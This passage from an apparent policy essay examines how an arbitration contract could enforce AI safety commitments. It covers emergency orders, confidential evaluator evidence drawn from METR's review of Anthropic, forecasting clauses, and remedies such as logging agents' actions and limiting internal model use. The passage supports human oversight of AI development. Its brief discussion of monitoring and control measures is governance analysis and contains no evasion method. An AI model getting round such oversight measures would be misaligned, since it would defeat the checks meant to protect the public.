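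UNCITRAL's clause on technical advisers would help with this by letting a tribunal appoint an independent specialist to sit with it and explain the technical material. Unlike an expert witness, the adviser does not write a report on who is right. Both sides must have a chance to comment on the adviser's explanations. An arbitrator trained in law could then ask what a benchmark interval means without letting the person who explains it decide the case.

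### Orders before a ruling

Suppose the coalition learns in December that the developer plans to give a more capable model to its whole research staff before the safeguards are in place. A decision in January would come too late, so the coalition would need a temporary order, which arbitrators call an interim measure.

Under the UNCITRAL Arbitration Rules, the coalition would normally have to show that, without the order, harm that money could not repair was likely, that this harm substantially outweighed the harm to the developer, and that its own claim had a reasonable chance of succeeding. The word "likely" is a serious obstacle here. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, and if the assessor had said the same of this developer, the coalition would struggle to argue that a catastrophe was likely. A five per cent chance of an enormous harm might justify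 a short delay, but it does not fit the usual test. The contract should therefore set its own test, for instance that a missed safety deadline is enough to justify a temporary order of up to 30 days.

An order to preserve evidence is easier to get, because the rules let arbitrators relax the requirements about harm. The coalition should immediately request an order that stops the developer from deleting its forecasts, the logs of its research models, and staff messages about the August report.

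All of this assumes that the arbitrator has already been appointed. That takes weeks, so several arbitration institutions will appoint an emergency arbitrator within a day or so, just to consider temporary orders. The Stockholm Chamber of Commerce's rules give the emergency arbitrator five days to decide, and the International Chamber of Commerce's rules give 15. The UNCITRAL Rules have no such procedure, so the drafters would have to adopt an institution's rules or write an equivalent into the contract.

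Not all courts treat an emergency arbitrator's order as an enforceable award, but American courts sometimes have. In 2013 a federal court in New York confirmed an order that Yahoo continue moving its search advertising in Taiwan and Hong Kong to Microsoft's system. So within weeks of a dispute, a technology company can be under a court-backed order to act. But that order held Yahoo to a commercial plan it had already agreed to in detail, which is easier for a judge to accept than a novel restriction on AI research.

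### Evidence that rivals must not see

The most useful document in the hypothetical case is the private version of the August report. The coalition has never seen it and knows of it only because the assessor described it.

METR's experience shows how much readers must rely on the evaluator when they cannot see the evidence. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that it had left things out and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

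METR had less access but reported more freely in a review it published two weeks earlier. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review but redacted nothing. Deeper access uncovers the kind of information that a company most wants to protect, so an evaluator that gains access may lose some freedom to publish.

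Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the redacted details could show other laboratories how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, and not only for commercial reasons. If the worry is that AI research is accelerating, publishing instructions for accelerating it would work against the purpose of a safety agreement.

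A tribunal can handle confidential material better than a public report can, because it can show a document to some people and not others. UNCITRAL's clause on confidentiality lets arbitrators restrict a document to the other side's lawyers or experts, admit it in redacted form, and require written promises of secrecy from everyone who handles it. The coalition's lawyers could then read the private report without its staff or the rival developers seeing it.

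The coalition could start with METR's table, which lists important evidence that an assessor saw but could not describe. It could turn that list into document requests with little change. Refusing to produce one of the items could count against the developer.

A weakness of this arrangement is that lawyers may not understand the forecasts they read, and most experts on frontier AI research have worked for a developer or will later. The coalition might have to hire an expert who agrees not to join a rival for a year. The assessor's staff would also be valuable witnesses, but they will have signed confidentiality agreements with the developer. The contract should release them in advance to testify to the tribunal, because arbitrators cannot easily compel outsiders to testify and the developer has little reason to grant permission later.

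Much of the METR evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure which was right. Access would let someone who disagreed with the assessor cross-examine the person who made the estimate, which the public could not do, but it would not remove that uncertainty.

Apart from its rules protecting documents, UNCITRAL's confidentiality clause is too strict for a public safety agreement, because it keeps even the existence of the case secret unless the parties change it. The coalition would do better to keep those rules and replace the rest with the later Accord rules, under which the PCA publishes the parties' names and a redacted award.

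### Proving what a company expected

Courts and tribunals often decide what people expected, usually from what they wrote before they had a reason to be careful. In this case the developer's expectations are fairly clear from the documents. In August it privately thought a factor above two "plausible". In early November it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as Anthropic did in an earlier version of its filing. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold.

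Whether this amounts to an expectation in August depends on what "expects" means. If it means thinking a doubling more likely than not, the developer should win on these documents, because its central estimate was below two and it thought the true figure was probably lower. If a serious possibility is enough, the coalition has the better case. The hypothetical clause does not specify which meaning applies.

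The clause also lacks a time limit. A company that expects its research to keep accelerating presumably expects the pace to double eventually, and may have expected this since its founding. The coalition could argue that a developer whose figure was 1.97 and rising must have expected it to pass two within months. The developer could reply that the figure came from one indicator, and that the policy concerned its current pace.

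The parties might also dispute whose expectation counts. A few enthusiastic engineers may have predicted a doubling in the spring while the board heard nothing about it until autumn. Anthropic staff told METR in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra estimates that AI might need to multiply researchers' effective labour by about ten to double overall progress, because progress also depends on other things. An employee who wrote "we are ten times faster" in August might therefore be describing a company that had just reached the threshold, or might be exaggerating.

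A better clause would remove most of these arguments:

> A developer expects a doubling if the officer responsible for its safety framework puts the chance of one within six months above 50 per cent. The officer shall record this estimate, with reasons, at the start of every quarter.

The arbitrator would then have a dated forecast to examine. The duty to record it is important because otherwise a developer's safest course would be to stop forecasting. An officer could still keep the contract from applying by always writing 49 per cent. If the assessor also made its own forecast from the same evidence, and the contract applied when either figure passed 50 per cent, "expected" would be no harder to adjudicate than a missed fire inspection.

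### What the tribunal could order

If the arbitrator finds for the coalition, the mildest remedy would be a declaration that the developer gave notice 74 days late. A declaration needs no enforcement, and it could matter a great deal to a company that was selling shares, because investors would want to know that an arbitrator had found its risk disclosures late. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic was preparing for what could be the largest initial public offering ever.

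Escrow, which the unions sought in the Accord cases, would add little here, because a large AI developer can install and pay for its own safeguards. To discourage delay, the contract could still require the developer to pay $1 million for each day of late notice. The developer would then owe $74 million, which might go to the legal fund or to independent safety research. Courts enforce awards of money more readily than any other kind. But a very rich company may decide the delay was worth the price, and courts in some countries will refuse or reduce a sum that looks like a punishment.

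An order to carry out safeguards comes closest to the Accord's purpose. It works if the assessor has already listed the safeguards, as the Accord's engineers listed repairs. For example, an arbitrator can order a company to record every action that AI agents take in training new models and to keep the records for a year, and a court can enforce that order. An order to "adopt adequate security" would be too vague, because an American judge can punish a company for disobeying an order only if its requirements were clear. Dutch law lets arbitrators attach a daily penalty to an order for specific safeguards, which would save the coalition some court proceedings.

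Because this threshold concerns AI speeding up research inside the company, the right remedy is a limit on internal use, such as barring a new model from training its successors until the safeguards are working. Halting deployment would be the wrong remedy, since it would cost the developer a lot of money and leave its researchers using the same model as before. Nobody outside the company could see whether the developer obeyed a limit on internal use, so the order would need an evaluator with access to the logs, and with more access than METR had. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

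The New York Convention does not exclude orders to stop doing something, so a court could enforce either kind of halt, and it may not refuse because it thinks the arbitrator was too cautious. The developer would argue that the contract never gave the arbitrator this power, or that the order violated public policy by restraining competition or harming customers who relied on the product. The drafters can answer the first argument by listing a halt among the remedies. They can weaken the second by limiting the halt to one developer and one model, and ending it as soon as the assessor confirms the safeguards. Even then, a judge might look hard for grounds to refuse an order that shuts down a product hospitals and banks use.

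An adjudicator is less likely to order a halt. According to UNCITRAL's notes, adjudication may be unsuitable when an order cannot be undone and money cannot make up for it. An adjudicator might still order a two-week halt, since the developer could claim its losses if a tribunal later disagreed, provided that the coalition had put up security for them. A nonprofit probably could not provide that security. The coalition would not dare to ask for a halt unless the contract capped its liability or had the legal fund cover it.

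### Duties too vague to break

A sceptic could reply that no developer would sign the clauses above. Developers' lawyers would change "shall carry out the safeguards that the Technical Assessor requires" to "shall take appropriate measures", and no arbitrator would find a breach. The Accord's own phrase "financially feasible" shows that even well-meaning drafters can write a term that is nearly impossible to apply.

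Developers also revise their thresholds as they learn. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since its previous report. Such changes can be sensible, since a misplaced threshold wastes effort that could be used to address real dangers. A developer that fears being bound to a bad threshold for five years has a fairly good reason to prefer vague wording.

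The Accord avoided this problem for buildings by leaving the details of each repair to the Safety Inspector. An AI contract can likewise authorize the assessor to write the list of safeguards, set their deadlines, replace a benchmark that is no longer informative, and move the threshold when the evidence changes. This keeps the contractual duty short and firm while allowing the details to change every quarter without renegotiation.

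A developer would reasonably want limits on that power because, like Gap, it would not want to accept open-ended obligations. The contract could require 30 days' notice of any new safeguard, confine the list to risks from automated research, cap the yearly cost, and let the developer challenge a safeguard before a separate panel within two weeks. The developer would have to implement the safeguard in the meantime, unless the panel suspended it.

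The parties would then fight less over wording and more over who sits on the technical body. If the developer can veto every candidate, it can keep the assessor's post empty, which would make its duty to obey the assessor as hard to breach as a duty to take "appropriate measures". An outside appointing authority that could fill a vacancy after 14 days would prevent this.

Some questions should not go to the technical body. Engineers can say whether a monitoring system catches nine out of ten dangerous actions. Deciding whether that is enough, given what the tenth might do, means judging how much risk other people should bear. The signatories would have to make that judgement themselves and write it into the agreement before anybody knows whose model it will stop.
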